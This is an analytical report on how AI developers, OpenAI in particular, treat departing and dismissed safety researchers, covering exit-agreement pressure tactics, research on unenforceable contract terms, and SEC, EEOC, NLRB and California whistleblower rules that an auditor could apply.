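- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that people can still follow a model's reasoning and catch misbehaviour. The letter states that he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

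They also denied leaking a story about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a technology news site. Rumours inside the company also concerned a board-level memo, and they wrote that nobody had ever raised it with them.

According to a report that emerged at the end of the month, OpenAI dismissed the three after checking their personal phones and finding that they had switched on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) includes this report and the researchers' position that they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. Disappearing messages are a common privacy setting, but they also delete the record that would have shown who was right, which is a problem for both the researchers and the company.

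The two accounts are partly compatible. Someone can break a rule on sensitive information while doing safety work in good faith, and an employer can enforce a real rule mainly against people it finds inconvenient. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during the Hugging Face investigation. If so, the policies could hardly have been as clear as the company claims, at least for Korbak. But an unsettled rule also makes it easier for an honest person to overstep. It would help to know what the written policy was in August, what the researchers' managers had approved, and whether OpenAI dismissed anyone else for similar conduct.

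On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas asked OpenAI for some of this information. They sent eleven sets of questions and requested answers by 13 November. Constantin reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups and oversight bodies. A full answer to that last question would give the number of cases, which neither side's account includes.

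It is doubtful that the three legally count as whistleblowers. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI, who thought Californian law protects staff who report internally or to the government, but not those who go to private organisations or the press. He was writing before the researchers had given their side, and he reserved judgment on whether OpenAI had acted rightly.

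### The chilling effect the three researchers feared

Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and most of it is about the company's current employees. They argued that if conduct that was normal in September could get someone dismissed in October, nobody at the company could know what was allowed. Wang wrote more bluntly on X that the message to remaining staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why".

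This kind of deterrence does not need an exit agreement. However mild OpenAI's separation papers were, a researcher who watched a colleague being escorted out might decide not to return METR's next call. An abrupt dismissal with no stated reason may frighten people more than a contract does, because they can at least read what a contract forbids.

How far the fear spread is uncertain. The letter describes former colleagues as afraid but quotes none of them, and the three researchers who wrote it have an obvious interest in presenting their dismissal as a danger to everyone. But employees who are afraid are unlikely to say so under their own names. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with external safety organisations. Doing so would take little effort and would help even if OpenAI was entirely right about the three.

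The same letter from Congress gives an example of the kind of information the public could lose. Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. According to the lawmakers, OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it replied to an earlier letter from Casar in August.

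The terms OpenAI offered the three when they left are not public. Their letter does not mention severance pay, equity or an exit agreement. They published four pages of criticism about a week after losing their jobs, so they may have refused to sign anything, not yet been asked to, or signed papers that left them free to speak. OpenAI promised in 2024 to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard papers, and the letter is consistent with OpenAI having kept that promise but does not prove it.

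OpenAI had dismissed a safety researcher over contact with outsiders once before, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. The commentary *OpenAI 8 the right to warn* discusses his account, in which the main official reason was a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier. He also said the company had told him that he was fired, rather than warned, because of a memo he wrote about its security. OpenAI has said that his security concerns did not lead to his departure. Four people in two and a half years are too few to show that there was a policy, but they are a good reason for an auditor to include dismissals in any sample of departures, and to check how long the company had known about an offence before it acted.

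### Published policies and outside ratings

A company can respond to cases like these by publishing a whistleblowing policy, which tells staff how to report a concern and promises not to punish them for it. OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, five months after the dispute over its exit papers. The policy covers reports made inside the company and to government agencies. Anthropic's commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy instead covers what former staff may say in public.

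Neither document would have settled the dispute of October 2026, because Korbak was talking to an evaluator that OpenAI had invited in, not complaining internally or reporting to a regulator. As outside evaluators gain more access to AI developers, more employees will probably be in his position, and they will not be able to learn what they may say from a policy that covers only disclosures to managers and government agencies.

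The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, grades AI developers in its AI Safety Index. The July 2025 edition covered seven companies. Its reviewers considered whether each company had published its whistleblowing policy, how good the policy was, and what was publicly known of its record with people who spoke up. Only OpenAI had published its policy in full. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports people who raise concerns at AI companies, began a campaign that summer to get the others to publish theirs. It also wanted evidence of how well the policies worked.

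It is reasonable to ask companies to publish their policies, since staff cannot rely on a policy they have never seen. But a published policy shows only how the process is designed. The index's reviewers worked from public information and companies' answers to a questionnaire, so they did not follow individual departures or read the related emails. OpenAI's lead on this measure in 2025 did not indicate how the company would handle the dismissals fifteen months later.

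The part of the index that covers a company's record comes closest to observing practice, but it can count only the cases that become public, and this bias is hard to remove. OpenAI's record looks long partly because its former staff leaked documents, testified and wrote letters. If another developer had pressured its departing staff just as hard and they had all stayed silent, its record would look clean.

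## How do deadlines, equity warnings, secrecy and legal letters deter people from speaking?

A company can keep departing employees silent without suing anyone or cancelling any shares. In the documented cases, much of the pressure came from short deadlines, warnings about equity, a duty to keep the terms secret, and legal threats. All four change what employees expect to happen if they speak, and those expectations may differ greatly from what the contract says or a court would allow.

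### Short deadlines

A departing employee who receives an exit agreement with a seven-day deadline usually doesn't know whether the terms are normal, whether a court would uphold them, or which other documents they depend on. To find out, she needs an employment lawyer with no ties to the company, a copy of the equity plan and, ideally, a conversation with someone who left earlier. Finding the lawyer could easily take most of the week.

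The deadline also means that doing nothing counts as refusal, whereas without one the offer would stay open. She may fear losing severance pay or shares just as her salary stops. Asking for more time is sensible, but it would show the company that she has doubts, and someone who will soon need a reference may prefer not to ask.

Company records document deadlines well, because they include the date the company sent the papers, the time of the signature and any emails refusing an extension, like the one an OpenAI representative sent to a departing employee in 2024. But the most frightened people are probably the least likely to ask for an extension, so a low number of refusals is weak evidence that the deadline did no harm.

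### Warnings about equity

Suppose a safety engineer called Omar is leaving an AI developer with vested equity worth $2 million. The exit agreement would bar him from criticising the company. If he refuses to sign, he stays free to speak, but he thinks there is a 10% chance that the company will find a way to take the equity. His expected loss from refusing is 10% of $2 million, or $200,000. He would give up $500,000 to stay free to talk about a safety problem he has seen, so he decides not to sign.

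Then someone from human resources mentions on the phone that not signing "could affect" his shares. The contract and the equity plan haven't changed, but Omar now puts the chance of losing the shares at 30%. His expected loss is therefore $600,000, and he signs.

He has reason to treat the remark as information, because the person on the phone presumably knows more than he does about how the company treats people who refuse. To move from 10% to 30%, he only has to believe that a company that intends to take his equity is about four times as likely to make such a remark as one that does not.

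The calculation leaves out legal fees and, more importantly, risk aversion. If Omar would spend $150,000 fighting for his shares, the expected loss rises to $215,000 before the phone call and $645,000 after it. Daniel Kokotajlo put his OpenAI equity at 85% or more of his family's net worth, and most people would pay well over the expected loss to avoid a gamble of that size. If Omar's equity is also about 85% of his wealth, he has roughly $350,000 in other savings. Economists often model risk aversion with logarithmic utility, which treats each halving of a person's wealth as equally painful. The table applies that assumption to Omar, without legal fees.

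| | Omar believes 10% | Omar believes 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from refusing to sign | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| Most he would pay to avoid the risk, with logarithmic utility | about $407,000 | about $1.02 million |
| His choice, if freedom to speak is worth $500,000 to him | Refuse | Sign |

Risk aversion lowers the estimate at which Omar changes his mind from 25% to about 13%, so a remark that raised his estimate by only three or four percentage points would have been enough.

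Omar cannot reliably estimate the risk. "Affect" might mean that the company will cancel his shares, exclude him from the next tender offer, or merely delay some paperwork, and he doesn't know how often any of these has happened. His best move is probably to ask the company to explain in writing and cite the relevant clause of the plan, but someone with four days left may not want to start an argument.

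A spoken warning leaves little trace. The best evidence may be something the departing employee wrote soon afterwards, such as a message to a friend or an email to the company that begins "you mentioned my shares". If she wrote nothing down, an auditor has to rely on what she and the other person remember of the phone call.

### Secrecy about the terms

Omar might have brought his estimate back down after one conversation with a former colleague who had refused to sign and kept her shares. A duty to keep the agreement secret makes that conversation unlikely, because people who signed can't discuss the terms. Those who refused did not accept that duty, but they may not realise that their experience could help anyone, and people still deciding whether to sign don't know whom to ask.

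Suppose twelve people have left Omar's team in two years. Nine signed, three refused, and nobody lost any equity. The company knows what happened in all twelve cases, but each person who left knows only their own. Omar sees only that none of them has criticised the company in public, and may conclude that they were content or that they knew of some danger he has missed.

Secrecy also affects people after they sign. A former employee who regrets signing can't easily find out whether others got better terms, or join them in asking to be released. She may fear that even asking about the agreement would breach it. If the wording permits it, she can still talk to a lawyer, but a lawyer who has never seen the company's other agreements can't tell her how the company usually behaves.

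The secrecy clause is easy to find in the contract, but its effects are much harder to see because it prevents conversations from happening. One possible sign is that former staff who left a few months apart each believe they were the only person who objected.

### Demand letters

Most people have never received a letter from a law firm accusing them of breaking a contract. Someone who receives one knows that the company has noticed something she said and has paid a lawyer. She may not know which remark prompted the letter, whether the claim has legal merit, or whether the company intends to sue.

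A demand letter can deter someone from speaking even if the legal claim is weak. Suppose a lawyer would charge Ruth, the invented safety researcher who received a letter after speaking on a panel, $8,000 to reply and $150,000 to defend the case. She is certain she would win but thinks there is a 20% chance the company will sue if she speaks again. If each side pays its own legal costs, speaking again has an expected cost of $30,000, on top of the $8,000 for the reply. Turning down the next panel costs her almost nothing. The company may have paid a few thousand dollars for the letter, and it can send a similar one to the next person for less.

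A vague letter deters more speech than a precise one. If the company had objected to one sentence about an unreleased model, Ruth could have avoided that subject and kept speaking about others. Since the letter did not identify the remark, she had to guess which one it meant, and the safest choice was to say nothing about testing.

A demand letter is easier to trace than a phone call because both sides usually have a copy. But if the recipient decides to stop speaking, there is no record of that decision unless she tells someone, and the company may simply record that it resolved the matter.

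### Do people obey terms that a court would not enforce?

Most of the relevant research is about non-compete clauses, which bar people from joining competitors. Some US states, including California, do not enforce them, but employers there use them anyway. Researchers can therefore study how people respond to a clause with little or no legal force.

*The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) draws on a nationally representative survey of about 11,500 people in the American labour force. Employees with non-competes often cited the clause as an important reason for turning down a competitor's offer, even in states that do not enforce such clauses. Their beliefs about whether the employer would sue and whether a court would enforce the clause were important predictors of whether they cited it.

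*Noncompetes and Employee Mobility* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2018), an early draft of the study, reported that employees refused about 40% of competitors' offers at least partly because of their non-compete clause. Employees who expected a lawsuit and a court order were nearly 60 percentage points more likely to refuse an offer because of the clause. That link was much weaker once the analysis accounted for whether the employer had reminded them of the clause. A reminder was associated with a 39-percentage-point increase in refusals, whereas the state's actual law did not predict whether employees saw their non-compete as a barrier. These are correlations, and employers may well remind the people they most expect to leave for a competitor.

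Prescott and Starr (2024) found that people tend to believe non-competes are enforceable, including their own, even when they clearly aren't. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, an earlier version of the article found that about 70% of employees in states that refuse to enforce the clauses thought they were enforceable, compared with about 75% in states that do enforce them. The law therefore made hardly any difference to what people believed. The mistake tends to last because employees who believe it put less effort into looking for jobs at competitors, where someone might have corrected them.

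Furth-Matzkin (2019), in *The Harmful Effects of Unenforceable Contract Terms*, found something similar among tenants. She asked 397 Massachusetts residents to read and sign a lease for an imaginary flat, then to imagine that rain had leaked through a roof the landlord had failed to repair and ruined their television. The leases differed only in how they treated the landlord's liability for negligence. One version accepted it, another disclaimed it, which state law does not allow, and the third did not mention it. People who had signed the illegal disclaimer were about eight times as likely to bear the cost themselves as those whose lease stated the law correctly.

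In a second experiment, people whose lease contained an unenforceable term were less likely to look up their rights online than people whose lease did not mention the subject, and searching did not fully correct their mistake. In a third experiment, accurate legal information helped considerably. The experiments involved small sums and a hypothetical flat, so the exact figures may not apply to a departing researcher, but the reluctance to look up one's rights probably does. A short deadline makes the problem worse by leaving less time to discover the mistake.

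### An experiment with a reminder

The best evidence on letters comes from a field experiment. For *Clause and Effect*, Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2026) worked with two investment firms in 2023 and sent about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters on behalf of the first firm. The job was to review eight CVs for up to one hour's pay. Each recruiter received one of three contracts at random. One had no non-compete clause, another had the clause on page seven of eight, and the third had it on the first page with a separate signature. All three contained a duty of confidentiality.

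Half of the recruiters who opened the contract with the clause hidden on page seven spent 2.6 seconds or less on that page, although they probably knew more about employment contracts than most people.

About four weeks after the recruiters finished, the second firm, a competitor, offered them similar work. At this stage the researchers found no evidence that the non-competes deterred anyone, even when the clause was on page one. Roughly four weeks later, the first firm sent its former recruiters a message about their obligations. For those with a non-compete, the firm restated the clause and added, "We will monitor your compliance with these requirements." The second firm then repeated its offer.

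After the message, 39% of the recruiters who had worked for the first firm without a non-compete were working for the competitor. Signing the visible clause lowered this share by an estimated 12 percentage points, and signing the hidden clause lowered it by an estimated 20. The effect did not differ meaningfully between states that do and do not enforce non-competes. The first firm had also agreed in advance never to enforce the contracts, so the clauses deterred recruiters who faced no legal risk.

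The first firm sent a reminder to everyone, so no group had a non-compete but no reminder, and some of the change could have another cause. The reminder is still the most likely explanation, given the timing and a comparison among 314 recruiters who had signed without opening page seven, where the non-compete appeared. Before the reminder, the clause made no detectable difference to them. Afterwards, recruiters with the clause were 12 percentage points less likely to be working for the competitor than those without it. Many recruiters with the clause probably first learned of it from the reminder.

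Experts who saw the design in advance expected the visible clause to deter people even before the reminder. In the experiment, the clause had no measurable effect on job moves for weeks, then a large one after a short, polite message. An auditor who judges pressure from the contract alone could make the same mistake as the experts.

### From job offers to safety warnings

There is reason to expect pressure to work better on safety disclosures than on job moves. A recruiter who turns down a job loses the pay herself, but most of the harm from a safety researcher's silence falls on other people, so a smaller threat is enough to outweigh the researcher's private benefit from speaking. The sums at stake are also far larger, and the message may come from a law firm.

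Other differences point the other way. An employer can see from a public profile that someone has joined a competitor, whereas a warning can be anonymous. Nobody feels obliged to change jobs, but some people feel obliged to report a serious danger and may do so whatever the consequences for them. AI researchers with valuable equity can pay for good legal advice if they have time to get it. Their fears are also sometimes justified, since courts do enforce many duties of confidentiality.

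It would be wrong to apply the experiment's 12 or 20 points to safety warnings. But it seems likely that there, too, people respond to what they believe the company will do, and that a reminder can change this belief even when the contract and the law stay the same.

*Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2026) provides some direct evidence about speech. It studied how Glassdoor reviews of employers changed after California, New Jersey and Illinois passed laws that stopped companies from using non-disclosure agreements to hide illegal conduct at work. The average rating fell by about 6%, and mentions of harassment rose by 24%, according to a summary by the Upjohn Institute, one of the researchers' institutes (*How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark*, 2026). Reviewers also became less likely to conceal who they were,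 which suggests that they were less afraid of retaliation.

Two other studies found similar effects on the press and on regulators. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) found that after states weakened non-disclosure agreements, news about the affected companies increased and became more negative. The increase came mainly from non-financial stories, such as those about legal issues. *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety* (Cheng, Li and Yang) found that whistleblowers prompted more inspections by the federal workplace safety agency and that reported violations rose. These whistleblowers are the closest parallel to an AI researcher who wants to report a danger to a regulator.

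All three studies measure the effect of a change in the law rather than of what managers tell departing staff. They also deal largely with misconduct or breaches of existing rules, whereas many AI risks don't involve breaking any rule. The research on non-competes does cover beliefs and reminders, but not warnings to the public. Together, these studies make it likely that pressure during offboarding suppresses some safety disclosures, but they don't measure how many.

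### Ordinary practice and pressure

Employers have good reasons for all four practices. A company that offers severance pay in return for a release needs to know at some point whether it has settled the leaver's claims, so the offer needs a deadline. If the equity plan takes something away from people who don't sign, the company should tell them. A leaver who lost shares under a rule nobody had mentioned would have a much better complaint than Omar.

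*Confidentiality and Whistleblowing* (2018) notes that secrecy helps companies protect intellectual property and stay ahead of competitors, and that the law generally supports it. AI developers also have reason to keep secrets because leaked weights could let a thief copy a model, and a detailed account of how a model helped with a cyberattack might help someone repeat it. Companies keep severance terms private so that one generous settlement does not become the starting point for the next negotiation.

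A legal letter is often the mildest way to deal with a real breach, because it gives someone who has kept confidential files the chance to return them before anyone goes to court. But the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2024-04* (2024) warned financial companies that threatening to sue an employee for whistleblowing may be unlawful discrimination. Because a letter can either address a breach or threaten a whistleblower, the details of what the company asks for matter a great deal.

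| Practice | Points to ordinary use | Points to pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Everyone gets enough time to see a lawyer, and the company extends it on request | The company gives critics less time, or refuses an extension without a business reason |
| Statement about equity | In writing, with the clause of the plan and the exact consequence of refusing | Vague or spoken, and made only after the leaver hesitates |
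| Confidentiality | Limited to identifiable secrets, such as source code or customer data | Extends to opinions, public facts or the existence of the agreement |
| Legal letter | Identifies the disclosure and asks for something specific, such as the return of files | Does not identify the remark, or demands silence on a whole subject |

None of these features alone proves pressure. An HR employee may give a vague answer about shares because she doesn't know the details, and a lawyer may leave out details to avoid repeating a secret. The evidence of pressure is stronger if several features appear in the same departure, or if the company treats critics differently from people who leave quietly.

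The recruiter experiment gives one reason to doubt that a broad restriction is necessary. Only about 4% of those who finished the first firm's task passed any of its CVs to the competitor, and Cowgill and colleagues found no sign that removing the non-compete increased this share. Every contract included a duty of confidentiality, which may have been enough. CVs are much less valuable than model weights, but an AI developer that says it needs a ban on criticism to protect its secrets should be able to explain why a confidentiality clause would not be enough.

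## When does the law look at conduct and not only at wording?

An auditor who finds that a company rushed a departing employee, or sent her a vague legal letter, still has to explain what was wrong by measuring that conduct against a standard, which auditors call a criterion. A company's own policy can serve as one, but not if the company has no policy on departures. The law supplies criteria that the company did not choose. In the United States, the most useful one for conduct comes from securities regulation.

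### Rule 21F-17(a)

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates American financial markets. In 2010 Congress told it to encourage whistleblowers, partly by paying them awards, and its Rule 21F-17 took effect in 2011. Paragraph (a) forbids "any action to impede" someone from contacting SEC staff directly about a possible breach of securities law. The eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, which contains the full text, lists enforcing a confidentiality agreement and threatening to enforce one as examples, with an exception for some agreements that protect lawyers' dealings with their clients.

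"Any action" is broad enough to include a phone call, an email or a lawsuit as well as a contract term. Since a threat can be enough, a demand letter could break the rule even if the company never sued. The rule applies to any "person", which includes individual managers and private companies, so it binds AI developers whether or not their shares are publicly traded. The law firm Seward & Kissel notes that one of the SEC's 2023 cases was against a private company, Monolith Resources.

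### When the wording was enough

The SEC's first case over restrictive wording, *In the Matter of KBR, Inc* (2015), concerned a confidentiality form rather than an exit agreement. KBR, an engineering company in Houston, had witnesses sign the form during internal investigations of staff complaints. They agreed not to discuss the interview without permission from KBR's law department, and accepted that they could be fired if they did. The SEC acknowledged that it knew of nobody the form had stopped from contacting it, and of no attempt by KBR to enforce the form. It still found a violation, because a witness who obeyed the form would have had to ask the company's lawyers before talking to the SEC.

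KBR's investigators used the form, which was an enclosure in their procedures manual, although company policy did not require them to. An auditor who asked only for mandatory policies could have missed the form.

The SEC reached a similar result over exit agreements in *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026). About 148 people who left the shoe retailer between 2020 and 2024 signed agreements that expressly let them file charges with the SEC and take part in its investigations. The same paragraph made them give up any award they might earn by doing so. A reader who checked only for a carve-out would have missed this waiver. Again, the SEC knew of no one who had stayed silent because of the agreement.

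Foot Locker began removing the waiver in March 2024, before the SEC contacted it, but missed some templates, which kept the waiver until June. An auditor should therefore collect every template in use, not just the newest. *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, describes the case as the first such settlement since January 2025 and the first under the SEC's current leadership. Troutman's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026) presents it as a sign that enforcement will continue across administrations.

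### D. E. Shaw's releases

The case closest to OpenAI's exit papers is the SEC's *In the Matter of D. E. Shaw & Co., L.P.* (2023). From 2011 to 2023, D. E. Shaw, a New York hedge fund firm, required about 400 departing employees to sign a release before they could receive deferred pay and other benefits, sometimes worth millions of dollars. The release stated that they had not filed a complaint against the firm with any government agency, so someone who had already gone to the SEC would have had to lie or give up the money.

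Some people who left voluntarily also agreed that if they did not sign the release, or revoked it, the firm would demand back any deferred pay it had given them, plus its legal costs. Many leavers received papers that repeated the confidentiality duty they had accepted on joining. The SEC observed that the people who had to sign releases, and the investment staff who got these reminders, generally had greater access to confidential information. The recruiter experiment by Cowgill and colleagues suggests that such reminders can matter more than the original clause.

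In March 2017 D. E. Shaw told all staff by email that no agreement stopped them from going to a regulator, and that they did not have to notify the firm. It put similar wording into its policies and had staff acknowledge some of them every year. But it did not change its employment agreement until 2019 or its release until the summer of 2023, after the SEC had begun investigating.

The firm's general message was therefore better than its exit papers. Someone leaving in 2022 would have had to remember an old email and trust it over the document in front of her, with her deferred pay at stake. The SEC knew of one former employee whom the agreements had initially discouraged from talking to it. An auditor who finds a good whistleblowing policy should still check whether the exit papers contradict it.

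### Lawsuits and access to computers

In two other cases, the violation depended at least partly on what people did. Collector's Coffee and Mykalai Kontilai had investors sign agreements not to approach government agencies, then sued one who had spoken to the SEC, and told other investors about the lawsuit. In *United States Securities and Exchange Commission v. Collector's Coffee Inc. et al*, federal judge Marrero (2021) ruled that this broke Rule 21F-17 and rejected arguments that the SEC had exceeded its powers and that the rule violated free speech. The defendants' argument that none of the investors had ever worked for them did not change the result.

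The judge found that the defendants had publicised the lawsuit "in order to chill further communication". Someone in human resources would be doing much the same thing by telling a departing employee that the company sued the last person who went to the SEC. The S.D.N.Y.'s *Final Judgment* (2025) permanently barred the defendants from breaking the rule again.

The SEC's case against David Hansen was based on his conduct alone. Hansen co-founded NS8, which sold fraud-prevention software. In August 2019 an employee told him and others that NS8 was overstating its number of paying customers. According to the SEC (2022), Hansen informed the chief executive, and the two removed the employee's access to the company's computer systems, including customer data. The chief executive fired the employee later that week. Hansen settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

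SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce voted against the settlement. In *Statement in the Matter of David Hansen*, Peirce (2022) objected that the order did not explain how Hansen had hindered the employee from talking to the agency. The employee had already sent in a tip, and the order did not state that Hansen knew of it. She counted only two concrete acts by Hansen himself: opening the employee's computer through an administrator account and leaving it, with the password, in the chief executive's office. In her view, these acts affected at most what the employee could report, not whether he could report it. The employee had also threatened to take his allegations to customers and investors, and she thought a broad reading of the rule could make it legally risky for companies to protect their data.

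Peirce's objection matters for offboarding because nearly every company cuts off access when someone leaves. If that alone impeded reporting, almost every departure would be a violation. An auditor can avoid this problem by comparing departures. If most researchers at Ruth's company kept their access until their last day, and Ruth lost hers an hour after complaining about a test result, the company should have to explain the difference. Peirce's distinction between what someone can report and whether she can report at all is less convincing in practice, because an agency can more easily ignore a tip without documents.

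The table gives the outcome of each case.

| Case | What the company or person did | Known effect on reporting | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBR (2015) | Made witnesses ask its lawyers before discussing interviews | None known | $130,000 |
| Collector's Coffee (2021) | Sued an investor for talking to the SEC and told others | The investor had already spoken | Permanent ban on repeating it; the sums in the judgment also cover fraud |
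| David Hansen (2022) | Opened an employee's computer and, the SEC found, helped remove his access | The employee had already sent a tip | $97,523 |
| D. E. Shaw (2023) | Tied deferred pay to a declaration that the leaver had filed no complaint | One former employee initially discouraged | $10 million |
| Foot Locker (2026) | Made leavers give up whistleblower awards | None known | $148,000 |

As Debevoise points out, Foot Locker paid $1,000 for each agreement. D. E. Shaw's penalty came to about $25,000 for each release, though it also covered the firm's employment agreements. The SEC did not explain the amounts. D. E. Shaw's penalty may have been higher because the firm had recognised the problem in 2017 but left its release unchanged for six years.

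Four of the five cases ended in settlements, so no judge in those cases ruled on the SEC's reading of the rule. The judge in the Collector's Coffee case relied on both the agreements and the lawsuit, so his ruling does not settle whether wording alone is enough to violate the rule. An auditor can still reasonably use the SEC's position as a criterion, as long as the audit report describes it as the regulator's view.

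### A dangerous model is not always a securities violation

The rule protects only communications with the SEC about possible violations of securities law. Suppose the test that worried Ruth showed that a model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. If her employer had told investors that the model passed every safety test, the result might be evidence that the company misled them, and the rule would protect Ruth's call to the SEC. She would not need to prove a violation first. But if the company had described the result accurately to investors, or released the model without making any claim about its safety, the link to securities law would be much weaker, even though the danger would be just as serious.

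A stock market listing probably widens the protection of Rule 21F-17 somewhat, because a listed company must tell investors much more about its business and risks. Even then, the rule does not cover conversations with journalists or outside evaluators. Tomek Korbak's contacts with METR, which he said OpenAI gave as the reason for dismissing him, were not communications with the SEC. An auditor who relied on the rule alone might pass a company that allowed departing staff to call the SEC but frightened them out of talking to anyone else.

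An auditor can still borrow the rule's test and ask whether the company did anything to impede a safety report to any suitable recipient. That would be stricter than the law, so the auditor should agree on it with the company or the client beforehand.

### Legal time limits for signing

Federal rules give workers aged 40 and over at least 21 days to consider giving up age-discrimination claims, and also regulate how the employer behaves during that time. FindLaw's *EEOC Issues Regulations on Releases/Waivers of Age Discrimination Claims* explains that the period rises to 45 days when the employer offers an exit programme to a group. An employee may sign early, but only if the employer has not induced her to do so by fraud, misrepresentation or a threat to withdraw the offer. A company can therefore break the rule by making such a threat over the phone, even if its written agreement gives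 her the full 21 days.

According to the EEOC, the 21 days start again if the employer makes a material change to its final offer, and neither side can shorten the seven days the employee then has to change their mind. The agreement must also advise the employee in writing to consult a lawyer. If the employer leaves out required information, it cannot fix the agreement by sending a letter later.

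Improper pressure can invalidate a waiver of age discrimination claims even if the paperwork is perfect. The EEOC gives two court cases that help show what counts as improper. In one, a company told an employee that he was losing his job in a reorganisation, but later claimed that the real reason was poor performance. The court threw out his waiver because of the fraud. In the other, a woman who was supporting her grandchildren argued that she had no real choice but to accept ten weeks' severance pay. The court held that her financial problems and the loss of her job did not amount to duress.

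A researcher who signs an exit agreement because her equity makes up most of her wealth probably cannot get out of it for that reason alone. She has a better argument if someone in human resources misled her about what would happen to the equity. An auditor should look for the exact words of any such statement and compare them with the equity plan.

For other discrimination claims, which have no fixed period, most courts consider all the circumstances, including whether the employee had enough time to read the agreement, whether the employer encouraged her to see a lawyer or discouraged her from doing so, and whether she had any say in the terms. The EEOC's list of these factors would make a good checklist for an auditor. An employee who overturns a waiver regains her right to sue for discrimination, but she may still be bound by a promise of silence in the same document.

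### Seven days in California

Under section 12964.5 of the California Government Code, an employer that offers an exit agreement to an employee of any age must tell her that she has a right to consult a lawyer and must give her a reasonable time of at least five business days to do so. The law firm AALRR, in *California's SB 331*, notes that employees under 40 have had this protection since 2022.

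A seven-day deadline usually meets the minimum of five business days. If Omar receives his papers on Friday 5 June 2026 and they expire on Friday 12 June, he has five business days, Monday to Friday, which is still very little time to find a lawyer and get advice. If the papers arrive on Friday 20 November and expire a week later, Thanksgiving leaves him at most four business days, which breaks the rule. An auditor therefore has to check the actual dates as well as the number of days in the template.

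Five days is only the minimum, and the period must also be reasonable. A company could argue that a week is enough for a two-page agreement that offers a month's pay. The argument is much weaker for a long agreement that depends on other documents and affects millions of dollars in equity, especially if the company has refused to send those documents.

The California Government Code also bars an employer from getting someone to sign before the reasonable period ends through fraud, misrepresentation, a threat to withdraw or change the offer early, or different terms for people who sign early. If a friendly manager tells Omar on Monday that he will get an extra month's pay for signing by Wednesday, and he signs by then, the company has broken this rule. If the company coldly refuses him another week and he signs on the last day, it may well have complied.

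OpenAI's 2024 emails are hard to judge under the Californian rule. A representative who refuses someone an extra week is enforcing the deadline, not asking her to sign before it. The warning that not signing "could impact your equity" fits the ban on misrepresentation better, but only if it was misleading and led someone to sign early. Otherwise, a critic would have to argue that the seven-day period was itself unreasonable. An auditor could reasonably record these emails as evidence of pressure without concluding that they broke the rule.

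The same section bars exit agreements from prohibiting the disclosure of unlawful acts in the workplace, including conduct that the employee has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful. Any non-disparagement clause that restricts what the employee can disclose about workplace conditions must state this exception. Employers may still protect trade secrets and confidential information that do not involve unlawful acts. Like the SEC's rule, the section does little for a researcher who is worried about a danger that no law forbids.

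### Offering an unlawful term

The National Labor Relations Board enforces the right of American employees to act together over pay and working conditions. In 2023 it decided, in a case about the Michigan hospital McLaren Macomb, that an employer can break the law merely by offering a severance agreement with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses, whether or not anyone signs it. On that view, an auditor would only need the agreement and proof that the company had offered it to a protected employee.

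This rule is not firmly settled. A federal appeals court upheld the order against the hospital in 2024 without endorsing all of the board's reasoning. In February 2025 the board's acting general counsel withdrew his predecessor's guidance on the decision, but this did not overturn the decision. The board's membership has changed since 2023, and a new majority may take a different view. An auditor should therefore get legal advice on which rule applied when each person left.

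The rule also leaves out many people who know about AI risks. The law excludes supervisors and managers from most of its protection, and the speech it covers is about working conditions. A researcher who complained that her safety team was dangerously understaffed might qualify, but one who warned the public about a model's abilities might not.

### Laws for people who report AI risks

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, more directly covers dangers that don't involve a breach of the law. It bars developers of the most advanced models from using a rule, policy or contract to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. It also bars retaliation against these employees, so an auditor can apply the law to a dismissal or a threat as well as to a contract. The largest developers must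 also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

The protection is narrow in other ways. It applies to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer who comes across a dangerous result may fall outside it. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law protects disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists or independent evaluators.

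The definition of a protected employee does not mention former staff. An exit agreement signed on someone's last day could still count as a contract with an employee. It is less clear that the law would cover a demand letter sent eight months later, like the one Ruth received.

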